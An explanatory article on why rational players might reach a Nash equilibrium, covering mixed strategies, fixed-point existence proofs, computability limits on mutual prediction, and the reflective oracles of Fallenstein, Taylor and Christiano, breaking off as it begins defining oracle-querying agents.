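# Nash equilibrium as the outcome of agents who reason about each other's reasoning

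## Why does Nash equilibrium need an explanation?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Economists use it to predict how bidders and competing firms behave, and political scientists use it to predict how people vote and how states act in an arms race. Biologists also apply it to animals and plants, which do not deliberate about their strategies.

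In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only her own strategy, but this definition doesn't explain why players would reach one. A player who wants the highest payoff needs probabilities for what the others will do. The others need probabilities for what she will do, and theirs depend on how they think she reasons about them. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, treat this infinite recursion as a core problem of the theory. One proposed solution is the reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that themselves consult it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced it in *Reflective Oracles* after more obvious ways of letting players predict one another had failed.

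### Games, strategies and equilibria

The standard definitions come from *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951). A finite game consists of a list of players, each with a finite list of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. The number measures how much the player values the result, taking into account everything she cares about. The players choose independently and cannot make binding agreements. A player may pick one action or randomize among several. A probability distribution over her actions is called a mixed strategy, and her expected payoff is the average of her possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

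Matching Pennies is the simplest game in which chance matters. Each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Player 1's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff, given what the others do. If player 2 shows heads with probability *q*, player 1 expects a payoff of *q* from heads and 1 − *q* from tails. Her best response is heads when *q* is above one half and tails when it is below. When *q* is exactly one half, every strategy is a best response. Player 2's payoffs are reversed. If player 1 shows heads with probability *p*, player 2 expects 1 − *p* from heads and *p* from tails.

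In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. If *p* were above one half, player 2 would show tails for certain, so player 1 would also want tails for certain, and *p* would be 0, a contradiction. Swapping heads and tails in this argument rules out a *p* below one half, and the same reasoning shows that *q* is also one half. So the game has one equilibrium, in which both players toss a fair coin and each has an expected payoff of 0.5.

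In the stag hunt, the players' interests do not conflict. Two hunters choose separately between hunting stag and hunting hare. They can catch a stag only if both hunt it, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Player 2: stag | Player 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: stag** | 1, 1 | 0, 0.5 |
| **Player 1: hare** | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If the other hunter goes for stag with probability *q*, hunting stag has an expected payoff of *q*, while hunting hare yields 0.5 regardless. This game has three equilibria: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each flips a fair coin to choose. The third is a poor arrangement because each expects only 0.5, and half the time one waits for a stag while the other chases a hare.

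A player in a mixed equilibrium has no positive reason to randomize in the equilibrium proportions. Nash showed that an equilibrium strategy can give positive probability only to actions that are themselves optimal, so every action in the mix must have the same expected payoff against the other players' strategies. In Matching Pennies, for example, always showing heads against an opponent who tosses a fair coin does exactly as well as tossing one's own coin. John Harsanyi observed at the seminar for the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues 1994), that a player in a mixed equilibrium has infinitely many other best replies, which makes such equilibria potentially unstable.

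### Every finite game has an equilibrium

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. The first published proof, in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950), takes about a page and uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

The idea is to treat a set of strategies, one per player, as a single point in a space. For Matching Pennies the space is a square with coordinates *p* and *q*. One point "counters" another if each strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a point that counters itself. At the point where *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.2, Player 1 faces mostly tails and wants tails, while Player 2 faces mostly heads and also wants tails, so the countering point is the corner where *p* and *q* are both 0. If *q* were 0.5 instead, every value of *p* would be a best response,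 and the countering points would fill a line segment.

Kakutani's theorem, as Glicksberg (1952) restated it before extending it to infinite-dimensional spaces, concerns a region that is bounded, includes its own edges and has no dents or holes. Each point of the region is assigned a non-empty set of points in the same region, also without dents or holes. If a sequence of points approaches a limit, and points chosen from their assigned sets approach a limit too, the second limit must belong to the set assigned to the first. Under these conditions, some point belongs to its own assigned set. For games, this means that a self-countering point exists whatever the payoffs are. This result depends on ties. As *q* rises through one half, player 1's best response jumps from tails to heads, and a rule that only jumped could miss the place where the two players' best responses meet. But at one half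 player 1 is tied and may mix heads and tails in any proportion, and the line segment of mixtures closes the gap.

Nash's 1951 proof replaces Kakutani's theorem with Brouwer's older one, which deals with continuous functions that send each point to a single point. Nash's function raises the weight on every action that would do better than the player's present mixture, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It leaves the players' mixtures unchanged only at an equilibrium. At the point just used, player 1 expects 0.38 while tails alone would earn 0.8. The function adds the difference of 0.42 to the weight on tails and divides both weights by 1.42, so *p* falls from 0.7 to about 0.49.

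Nash's existence theorem establishes that a consistent set of strategies exists, but it doesn't explain how players would settle on it. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, point out that the adjustment process in Nash's proof fails to converge to an equilibrium, and they prove that the same is true of every adjustment process that meets a short list of minimal requirements. Calculation has limits as well. If payoffs may be any computable numbers, an equilibrium in computable strategies always exists, but Prasad (2009), in *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games*, proved that no single algorithm finds an equilibrium for every game.

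### Maximising expected payoff is not enough

Nash did offer a reason to expect equilibrium from rational players, in a doctoral thesis whose interpretive pages stayed unpublished for decades. Suppose there is a rational prediction of how a game will go. It should be unique, the players should be able to work it out, and knowing it should not lead any of them to act against it. A prediction with these properties has to be a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise some player who knew it would do something else. At the Nobel seminar the economist Eric van Damme, as Kuhn and colleagues record, listed what the argument takes for granted: that players actively randomise, that they know both the game and its solution, and that there is only one solution. (The thesis also contains a second defence, in which large populations play the game over and over and need no elaborate reasoning. That is a theory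 of learning, and it does not bear on two people who meet once.)

The argument does not apply to the stag hunt, because the game has three equilibria. We can drop the assumption that the players know the solution and require only that each maximise expected payoff. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability 0.8 expects 0.8 from stag and hunts stag. A hunter who puts that probability at 0.3 hunts hare. Both have maximised correctly, but if they are playing each other, the first gets nothing and would have done better hunting hare, so their actions are not an equilibrium.

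One might hope that the first hunter's belief was somehow irrational. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* contains a careful treatment of this hope, using two friends who want to meet at one of two parties. Meeting at the better party is worth 3 to each, meeting at the worse one is worth 2, and missing each other is worth 0. Going to the worse party is right for anyone who is more than 60 per cent confident of finding the other there. Can you be that confident, if each of you knows that the other is rational? You can if you think your friend is more than 60 per cent confident that you will go there, which makes sense if your friend thinks the same of you, and so on up without end. Nothing in this tower of beliefs is incoherent, although it is hard to see how anybody would arrive at it. (Economists call actions that such towers can support rationalizable.)

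Assigning probability one half to each party because you don't know where your friend will go doesn't help either. With those odds, you should go to the better party. But your friend, reasoning the same way, will certainly go there too, so one half was the wrong probability. In the stag hunt, assigning one half happens to leave you exactly indifferent between stag and hare, so the assumption isn't contradicted, but it gives you no reason to choose one over the other.

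Rational players may not play the equilibrium even when a game has only one. In Matching Pennies, a player who believes the other will toss a fair coin can show heads every time and still maximise their expected payoff. According to the same chapter, rational players would reach the equilibrium if we also assumed that each can replicate the other's deliberation, or at least its end point.

### What a player holds fixed

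The phrase "given what the others do" can be read in two ways, depending on the theory of rational decision. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action whose causal effects have the highest expected payoff, holding fixed whatever the action does not cause. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it. The two theories usually agree, but they differ when an action is evidence of something it does not cause. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Two prisoners can each confess or stay silent. Their payoffs are −5 each if both confess and −1 each if both stay silent; if only one confesses, that one gets 0 and the other −8. The causal reasoner confesses because her choice has no influence on the copy's, and confessing is better for her whatever the copy does (0 against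 −1 if the copy stays silent, −5 against −8 if it confesses). The evidential reasoner stays silent because the copy will do what she does, so she gets −1 if she stays silent and −5 if she confesses.

Causalists reply that she is passing up a gain she could have had whatever the copy decided, while evidentialists reply that pairs like theirs reliably end up better off. The definition of a best response matches the causal theory, because it varies one player's strategy and holds the others fixed. Mutual confession is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and two evidential copies do not play it. In the stag hunt, an evidential reasoner facing her copy compares a payoff of 1 with a payoff of 0.5 and hunts stag. A causal reasoner in her position still needs a probability for what the copy will do.

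### Why players cannot simply compute each other

That probability could come from players replicating one another's deliberation. The most direct way to make this possible is to make the deliberation explicit, by treating each player as a computer program that has as much time and memory as it needs and receives the other player's source code. The mathematical model of such a program is the Turing machine.

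Two programs can have access to each other's code without either containing an endless series of copies of itself. Fallenstein and colleagues note that such programs can be built with the technique behind the logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, which shows that one can always write a program that obtains its own complete text and computes with it. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the technique with a program that recognises its twin. It has four commands. The first writes a certain text on the tape (the machine's memory), and that text is the wording of the other three commands. The second checks that the opposing program has four commands and that its last three match the text on the tape. The third checks that the opponent's first command is an order to write that same text. The fourth prints one answer if both checks succeed and a different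 answer otherwise. The program stores most of itself once, as data, and uses that text both to check the opponent's last three commands and to work out what the first should be.

Suppose the players are two programs that can read each other, and each decides by running the other to see what it does. Program A starts by simulating B, which starts by simulating A, and so on without end, so neither program ever halts. They fail to reach a prediction even in the stag hunt, where consistent predictions exist (both hunt stag, or both hunt hare).

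Two deterministic programs playing Matching Pennies cannot both predict each other correctly and choose a best response, even if they analyse each other's code by some method cleverer than brute simulation. If the coins match, player 2 has lost, and would have shown the other face after correctly predicting player 1's choice. If the coins differ, player 1 has lost, and would have switched after correctly predicting player 2's. Logicians call this pattern of argument diagonalisation, which means taking any supposed predictor and building something that does the opposite of what it predicts.

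The economist Ken Binmore made the general argument in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), where he imagined a game that opens with machines exchanging their Gödel numbers, numerical codes that describe each machine completely. A perfectly rational machine ought then to be able to predict what the others will do. A universal machine, which can run any other machine from its description, can do this, but it cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game", in a passage quoted by Fallenstein and colleagues. Binmore concluded that perfect rationality is, in this sense, an unattainable ideal.

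How bad the failure is depends on what a player does if its program never halts, which the ordinary description of a game doesn't specify. Rubinstein gives each player a default action for this case. If the two defaults form a Nash equilibrium, then each player has a program that gives a best response to every opposing program. In the stag hunt with hare as the default, such a program computes what the opponent will do against it and does the same. If the computation never ends, both hunters default to hare, which is again a best response. When two such programs play each other, neither halts and both players hunt hare. If the default were stag, both would hunt stag. Both outcomes are equilibria, but the default actions determine which one the players reach, and their reasoning contributes nothing.

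In Matching Pennies, no pair of defaults is an equilibrium, and the same construction helps only one player. If both players default to heads, player 1 can have a program that always matches player 2's choice. Player 2 then loses to that program whatever program it uses, so player 2 has no program that is always right.

Two papers from the early 1990s showed that these limits are general. In *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, Anderlini (1990) considered Turing machines that receive all the relevant information as input and must then play. No machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice, even if we consider only machines that optimise. Anderlini traced this difficulty to the lack of any procedure that can always decide whether a given player is rational.

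Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that rational play is possible and leads to a Nash equilibrium when the players' algorithms are common knowledge, the games belong to a natural class of solvable ones, and the opponents also use rational algorithms. The same holds on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain needs its own solution algorithm, and no algorithm is rational on all of them. The result is positive, but it mostly shifts the problem to explaining how the players came to use algorithms suited to the same domain.

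Rubinstein doubts that economists can learn much about bounded rationality from these theorems, which show that no machine is always rational. He thinks the interesting difficulties come from simpler limits on time, program size and observation. That seems right about human beings, but the question about equilibrium concerns idealised players who have no such limits, and the problem with Matching Pennies persists however much computing power they have.

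The difficulty of predicting each other persists even if the players have more computing power than any computer could. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Suppose both players have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers this question correctly for all ordinary programs. A player with the oracle can predict any ordinary program by checking whether it halts and, if it does, running it. But the opponent also has the oracle, so it is not an ordinary program, and, as Fallenstein and colleagues observe, a machine with a halting oracle cannot in general predict another machine that has one. A stronger oracle that covers machines with halting oracles leads to the same problem if both players have it.

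The players need an oracle that answers correctly about machines that use the same oracle. Diagonalisation shows that an oracle with fixed answers can't do this. A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 0 or 1, then output the other, which makes either answer false. This argument assumes that the oracle must commit to one answer, just as the argument about Matching Pennies assumed that each player definitely shows heads or definitely shows tails. Classical game theory drops the assumption about players by allowing mixed strategies, and a reflective oracle drops the one about oracles by allowing random answers.

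## What is a reflective probability assignment?

A table listing the probability of each answer to each question completely describes an oracle that answers at random. The table is a reflective assignment if the answers are true of the oracle itself, even when the questions concern programs that consult it. Benya Fallenstein's *Topological truth predicates* (2014) developed this idea for sentences of set theory, and a version for computer programs followed soon after. The version for sentences is more abstract but shows more clearly which questions such an oracle can handle.

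### Pairs of sentences

The logician Alfred Tarski showed in 1936 that no sufficiently expressive language contains its own truth predicate, a formula that holds of exactly the true sentences of that language. If one did, it could also express "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it wasn't. Fallenstein settled instead for a comparison between two sentences that cannot both be true.

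The language is that of set theory with one added symbol, θ, which stands for a function that takes the code numbers of two sentences, φ and ψ, and returns a number from 0 to 1. Fallenstein calls any such function an assignment. We can think of θ(φ, ψ) as the probability that an oracle returns 1 when given the pair, where 0 is a verdict for φ and 1 is a verdict for ψ. Sentences in this language can mention θ, so their truth may depend on the assignment. For example, "θ gives this pair more than 0.9" is true for only some assignments.

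A pair (φ, ψ) is a query if the set of assignments that make φ true and the set that make ψ true are disjoint and open. An assignment θ′ reflects an assignment θ if, for every query (φ, ψ), θ′(φ, ψ) is 0 when θ makes φ true and 1 when θ makes ψ true. An assignment is reflective if it reflects itself.

The sets must be disjoint because, if φ and ψ were both true of θ, the pair would need the values 0 and 1 at once. Openness means that if φ is true of θ, it is also true of every assignment whose values are close enough to θ's on some finite list of pairs. "θ gives this pair more than 0.9" meets this condition, because any value above 0.9 stays above it after a small enough change. "θ gives this pair at least 0.9" does not, because it is true when the value is exactly 0.9 but false after any decrease.

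A pair of sentences that refers to its own value shows why the conditions must be open. Let φ be "θ(φ, ψ) is greater than one half" and let ψ be "θ(φ, ψ) is less than one half". If the value is above one half, φ is true, so the value should be 0. If it is below one half, ψ is true, so the value should be 1. At exactly one half, neither sentence is true and no rule is broken, so every reflective assignment must give the pair this value. If φ were instead "θ(φ, ψ) is at least one half", which is not an open condition, φ would also be true at one half and the value would have to be 0, so no value would be consistent.

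When neither sentence is true, any value from 0 to 1 inclusive is acceptable. An answer of 1 therefore shows that φ is not true, since the oracle would otherwise have been certain to answer 0, but it doesn't show that ψ is true. In the stag hunt, φ could be "stag has the higher expected payoff" and ψ "hare has the higher expected payoff". A hunter who hunts stag on 0 and hare on 1 never picks the worse action, and when the two payoffs are equal, the oracle may randomise without lowering the hunter's expected payoff.

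A sentence that does not mention θ is true of every assignment or of none, and the set of all assignments and the empty set are both open. If ψ is a sentence of ordinary set theory and φ is its negation, then θ(φ, ψ) is 1 when ψ is true and 0 when it is false. A reflective assignment thus contains a complete truth predicate for the original language, and gives less than full information only about sentences that mention θ.

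### Questions about programs

Paul Christiano commented under Fallenstein's post that few people would be able to follow the idea in this form. He had discussed a version for computer scientists with the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson in March 2013, and had worked it out with Jessica Taylor the following month. In that version, the oracle took a program and estimated the probability that it outputs 1. Fallenstein replaced the estimate with a yes-or-no answer to whether the probability exceeds a threshold, and Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used this form in their 2015 paper.

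The programs are probabilistic oracle machines, which can flip coins and put questions to an oracle O. A query is now a machine M together with a rational number p between 0 and 1. It asks, roughly, whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and O returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. Fallenstein and colleagues call the oracle reflective if it satisfies two conditions for every machine that halts with probability 1 and outputs either 0 or 1:

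- If P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

The circularity arises because P(M = 1) is the probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with O itself. If P(M = 1) equals p, the oracle may give either answer with any probability. For example, if M outputs the result of a fair coin flip, then O(M, 0.4) is always 1, O(M, 0.6) is always 0, and O(M, 0.5) can be 1 with any probability.

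In the earlier notation, φ is "P(M = 1) is less than p" and ψ is "P(M = 1) is greater than p". They cannot both be true, and they are open if the machine is sure to halt. Such a machine almost certainly finishes within some finite number of steps. In those steps it can make only finitely many different queries to the oracle, so a slight change in the oracle's probabilities changes P(M = 1) only slightly.

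Each answer is a single bit, but a program can combine several to find P(M = 1) to any desired accuracy. It tests the threshold 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the interval. After ten questions, the interval is less than a thousandth wide. If a threshold equals P(M = 1), the answer to that question is random, but Wyeth and colleagues show that the search still converges to the right value. Because the program never runs M during the search, two players can predict each other this way without simulating each other endlessly, as ordinary programs would.

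Separate calls to the oracle are independent random events, even when the question is the same, so the table of probabilities fully describes the oracle. Matching Pennies shows why the definition needs this independence. Suppose player 1 asks the oracle a question and shows heads or tails depending on the answer. If both calls returned the same answer, player 2 could ask the same question, show the opposite face, and win every time, whatever probability player 1 used. With independent calls, player 2 can learn how likely player 1 is to show heads but not which face player 1 will show.

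### The liar machine

A simple diagonalisation argument rules out an oracle with fixed answers. Fallenstein and colleagues define a machine M = 1 − O(M, 0.5), which queries the oracle O about whether M will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer.

Let *a* be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this question. The machine outputs 1 when the answer is 0, so P(M = 1) = 1 − *a*. If *a* < 1/2, then P(M = 1) > 1/2, so the oracle should always answer 1, which contradicts *a* < 1/2. If *a* > 1/2, then P(M = 1) < 1/2, so the oracle should always answer 0, which is also a contradiction. If *a* = 1/2, then P(M = 1) = 1/2 and neither condition applies. Fallenstein and colleagues give this as a consistent solution, and Wyeth and colleagues add that it is the only one, so every reflective oracle answers the question about the liar machine with a fair coin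 flip. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, draws the same conclusion from the same example.

The coin is fair because the threshold is one half, not because of ignorance. If the threshold were 0.3, P(M = 1) would have to be 0.3 by the same reasoning, so the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7.

A machine that outputs whatever the oracle answers, M = O(M, 0.5), has three consistent answers, whereas the liar machine has one. If the oracle always answers 1, the machine always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. Always answering 0 is correct for the same reason, and a fair coin flip also works, but any other probability fails. With an *a* of 0.8, for example, the machine would output 1 with probability 0.8, so the oracle should have answered 1 every time. The stag hunt likewise has three equilibria, while Matching Pennies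 has one. Because the copying machine has several consistent answers, there is more than one reflective oracle.

### Machines that may never halt

If a machine may fail to halt, the two conditions can be impossible to satisfy. Suppose a machine repeatedly asks the oracle whether it outputs 1 with probability above one half, and halts with output 1 the first time the oracle answers 0. If the oracle has any chance of answering 0, it eventually will, so the machine is certain to output 1 and the oracle should always have answered 1. But if the oracle always answers 1, the machine runs forever and outputs 1 with probability 0, so the oracle should have answered 0.

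Fallenstein's first version with thresholds handled such cases by having the oracle return 0 for any program that might fail to halt with some oracle, as Jessica Taylor (2015) recounts in *Forum Digest*. As a side effect, a program could find out whether an ordinary program halts by checking how the oracle treated it. Benya Fallenstein (2015), in *Multibit reflective oracles*, dropped the rule and let the answers about machines that do not halt be partly arbitrary. That version also handled programs that output a stream of bits, which Fallenstein wanted for theories of prediction. In a later post, *Single bit reflective oracles are enough*, Fallenstein went back to the simpler oracle, which can do the same work if programs query it about each bit given the bits before it.

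The 2015 paper covers all machines by changing only the condition for answering 0. The oracle must now answer 0 if the machine outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − *p*. For a machine that is sure to halt, this is the same as outputting 1 with probability less than *p*. For other machines the new condition is weaker, and it restores openness. If a machine outputs 0 with probability above 1 − *p*, the probability passes that level within some finite number of steps, and a small enough change in the oracle keeps it above. The old condition was not open because a machine that never halts with one oracle may halt and output 1 with a slightly different one. The new condition also allows for the machine that keeps querying the oracle about itself. If the oracle always answers 1, the machine never halts and so never outputs 0, which means nothing requires a different answer.

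Recent papers state the definition with a single number *q* for each machine. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, requires *q* to lie between P(M = 1) and 1 − P(M = 0). The oracle answers 1 if the threshold is below *q* and 0 if it is above *q*, and may randomise only when the two are equal. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs for ever. Then *q* can be any number from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle in effect divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, which gives a proper probability distribution. Kusum needs this for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs all the programs that might have produced the data, including those that get stuck. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used a looser definition that let the oracle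 randomise anywhere between the two bounds. The single-number definition extends more easily to machines with more than two possible outputs.

Because of this freedom, a reflective oracle is not a halting oracle. We could build a machine that runs a program X and outputs 1 if X halts. If X halts, *q* must be 1. If X runs forever, *q* can be anything from 0 to 1, including 1, so an answer of 1 does not show whether X halts. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that no algorithm, however it queries the oracle, decides halting correctly with every reflective oracle.

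### Why reflective assignments exist

The liar machine has a consistent answer, but a reflective oracle must answer infinitely many questions consistently at once, and any of them may concern machines that query the oracle about the others. The proof that such an oracle exists has the same structure as Nash's first proof that equilibria exist, and it is simplest for assignments to pairs of sentences.

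An assignment can be written as an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one entry for each pair. The set of all such lists is an infinite-dimensional cube. The cube is convex, because averaging two lists entry by entry gives another list in the cube. It is also compact, by Tychonoff's theorem. Here compactness means that every infinite sequence of lists has a subsequence in which each entry converges.

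For each assignment θ, let *f*(θ) be the set of all assignments that reflect θ. This definition isn't circular, because θ is held fixed and every sentence is either true or false of it. An assignment reflects θ when it gives each query 0 if φ is true, 1 if ψ is true, and any number from 0 to 1 if neither is. No query has both sentences true, so at least one assignment reflects θ, such as the one with 1 wherever ψ is true and 0 everywhere else. The set *f*(θ) is also convex and closed, since the allowed values for each entry are either a single number or the whole interval from 0 to 1.

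We also need *f* to have a closed graph. This means that if the sequence θ₁, θ₂, … converges to θ, the sequence θ′₁, θ′₂, … converges to θ′, and each θ′ₙ reflects θₙ, then θ′ reflects θ. To prove this, take a query whose sentence ψ is true of θ. The assignments that make ψ true form an open set, so ψ is also true of every θₙ from some point onwards. From that point every θ′ₙ gives the query the value 1, so θ′ does too. If φ is true of θ, the same argument yields 0, and if neither is true there is nothing to check. The argument needs openness because a sentence such as "at least one half" can be true of the limit without being true of any θₙ.

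These are the conditions of the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem, so some θ belongs to *f*(θ). This θ is reflective, meaning that it reflects itself. Cole Wyeth noted in a comment on Fallenstein's 2015 post that sequences are enough to check the graph here because the list has countably many entries, but they might not be enough for a larger collection.

For programs the proof needs one more ingredient, because the oracle's probabilities do not directly show what a machine will do. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore add a second table. It contains a number for every machine in every possible state of its memory, which stands for the probability that the machine will end by outputting 1. Four rules connect these numbers:

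- If the next step is an ordinary computation, the number equals that of the state it leads to.
- If the next step is a coin flip, the number is the average for the two resulting states, weighted by the coin's probabilities.
- If the next step is a call to the oracle, the number is again a weighted average, with weights from the table of the oracle's answers.
- If the machine has halted, the number is its output, 0 or 1.

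The oracle's answers also depend on these numbers. For a query (M, p), the answer must be 1 if M's number is above *p* and 0 if it is below *p*. Kakutani's theorem, applied to the two tables together, gives a pair that satisfies all the rules at once. Following the rules step by step then shows that a machine's number is at least the probability that it outputs 1 and at most the probability that it does not output 0, which are the bounds on *q*. The rules can leave the number free within these bounds. If a machine is stuck in a loop, for example, they require only that each state have the same number as the next, so any number will do.

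Like Nash's proof, this one shows that a solution exists without showing how to find it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein observe that it also relies on the axiom of choice, and give a constructive proof instead.

### Fixing some answers in advance

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for any oracle O and any set R of queries, there is an oracle O′ that satisfies the reflection conditions for every query in R and answers all other queries with the same probabilities as O. This is stronger than showing that a reflective oracle exists. It means we can choose the answers outside R however we like and still find answers inside R that are true given those choices. The proof is nearly the same as the existence proof. Holding some entries of the list constant leaves a slice of the cube, which is still convex and compact, and the remaining entries follow the same rules as before.

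The dictated answers need not be true. Suppose we leave the query about the liar machine out of R and dictate that the oracle always answers 1 to it. The liar machine then always outputs 0, so the dictated answer is false. The oracle's answers to queries in R are still correct given this output. For example, if R includes a query about a second machine that runs the liar machine and copies its output, the oracle correctly answers that the second machine will output 0. This oracle is reflective on R but not on all queries.

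If we fix some of an oracle's answers in advance, the oracle can be fully reflective only if those answers are themselves correct. Wyeth and colleagues describe a simple case, in which a set of machines query the oracle only about machines in the same set. Suppose we have answers about these machines that satisfy the reflection conditions. We can fix those answers and use the theorem to obtain the rest. The machines never query the new answers, so their behavior doesn't change and the fixed answers remain correct. The copying machine forms such a set by itself, since it queries the oracle only about itself. We can choose any of its three consistent answers, set its other thresholds to match, and extend the choice to a complete reflective oracle. The same method later lets us choose which equilibrium the players of a game will reach.

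Fallenstein's 2014 post has a theorem of this kind for sentences. We can fix some values in advance if, however we fill in the rest, some assignment with the same fixed values reflects the result. The theorem then guarantees an assignment that is reflective on all queries. The 2015 theorem drops this requirement and guarantees correct answers only within R.

The extension theorem also shows that a reflective oracle can contain a great deal that its machines do not determine. Wyeth and colleagues consider a machine that never halts. For any number from 0 to 1, some reflective oracle has that number as the machine's *q*, even if no program can compute its digits on its own. A program that questions this oracle about the machine can then recover as many of the digits as needed. Two reflective oracles can therefore both answer correctly about machines that halt and still differ in ways that have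 nothing to do with any player's behaviour.

### The reflection principle of 2013

Fallenstein drew on mixed strategies and an earlier result about logic. In *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (March 2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, announced a paper by Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They showed that although a language cannot contain its own truth predicate, it can contain a function P that assigns a probability to each of its sentences, including sentences about P.

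*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, an informal guide to the paper, gives the details. P must be coherent, so that, for example, the probability of a sentence φ is the sum of the probabilities of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ". P must also be accurate about its own values, so whenever P(φ) lies strictly between two rational numbers *a* and *b*, P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between *a* and *b*".

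Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 0.3". If P(G) were above 0.3, P would be certain of this, and G would have probability 0. If P(G) were below 0.3, P would be certain of that, and G would have probability 1. So P(G) must be exactly 0.3. The principle doesn't require P to be certain of this exact value, which would lead to a contradiction because P would then be certain that G was false. P gives probability 1 to the claim that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but only probability 0.3 to the claim that P(G) is below 0.3. The paper describes this as "tolerating an infinitesimal error".

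Both approaches restrict exact self-knowledge at a boundary, and both prove existence with Kakutani's theorem. P describes degrees of belief, which have to fit together across sentences as one probability distribution, while a reflective oracle's numbers are the chances of actual answers. When an oracle is asked about the liar machine, it flips a coin, and other machines can depend on the result. The coin flip doesn't reflect any uncertainty on the oracle's part. This makes the oracle the better model for a game, where a mixed strategy has to produce a definite action.

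Another limit of the 2013 principle is that P can satisfy it but cannot assign probability 1 to the general statement that it does. This matters for a system meant to reason about its own reliability. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a later forum post, extends this result by showing that if P satisfies the principle, it must assign probability 0 to the combined claim that P is coherent and obeys a version of the principle stated inside the language. The post came out of an attempt to design a probabilistic logic that could reason about reflective oracles. Players who consult an oracle about a game don't need that ability, because each only has to ask which of two actions has the higher expected payoff.

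## How does maximising expected payoff produce a Nash equilibrium?

A player with two actions only needs to ask a reflective oracle which action has the higher expected payoff. Fallenstein and colleagues define an agent whose whole program is to ask that question, and prove that several such agents sharing one oracle play a Nash equilibrium. The result began as a forum comment by Taylor, who announced a paper draft about it in *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria*, posted under the name jessicata (2015).

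### The world as a program

The agent's environment is a probabilistic oracle machine W, called the world program, which simulates everything that happens and outputs a description of the result. The agent's decision procedure A is also a machine, and W runs it when the agent acts. In Fallenstein and colleagues' simplest example, W outputs $20 if A outputs 0 and $15 otherwise. If the agent is unsure what kind of world it is in, W picks a world at random according to the agent's probabilities and simulates it. An expected payoff calculated from W therefore takes the agent's uncertainty into account.

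A table *u* gives the agent's payoff for each result as a rational number from 0 to 1. Limiting the range loses no generality, because adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes which action she prefers.

To choose well, the agent has to know what each action would lead to, including the action it won't take. Under causal decision theory, it works this out by changing the action and holding fixed everything the action doesn't cause. Let C(*a*) be the world program W with action *a* written in where W would have run A. For a robot, C(0) and C(1) would simulate the world with the output signal of its decision-making component overwritten by 0 or by 1. In the money example, C(0) outputs $20 and C(1) outputs $15, whichever action the agent chooses.

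Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent has this causal model and do not explain where it comes from. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows why the assumption matters, using agents that lack such a model and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If an agent calculates expected payoffs by conditioning on its own action, and already knows that it will take the $5, then the expected payoff of taking the $10 is zero divided by zero. An agent that searches for proofs about its own behaviour may prove that if it takes the $10, it will get nothing, and therefore take the $5. The statement it proved is then true, but only because the agent does not take the $10. C avoids both problems because it is a program that runs on either input.

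### One question to the oracle

The agent can't estimate its expected payoffs by running C(0) and C(1) many times and averaging the results. If the world contains other agents that do the same, they will simulate one another for ever. Fallenstein and colleagues instead define a machine E that works as follows:

1. Run C(1) and look up the payoff, *u*₁.
2. Run C(0) and look up the payoff, *u*₀.
3. Output 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2, and output 0 otherwise.

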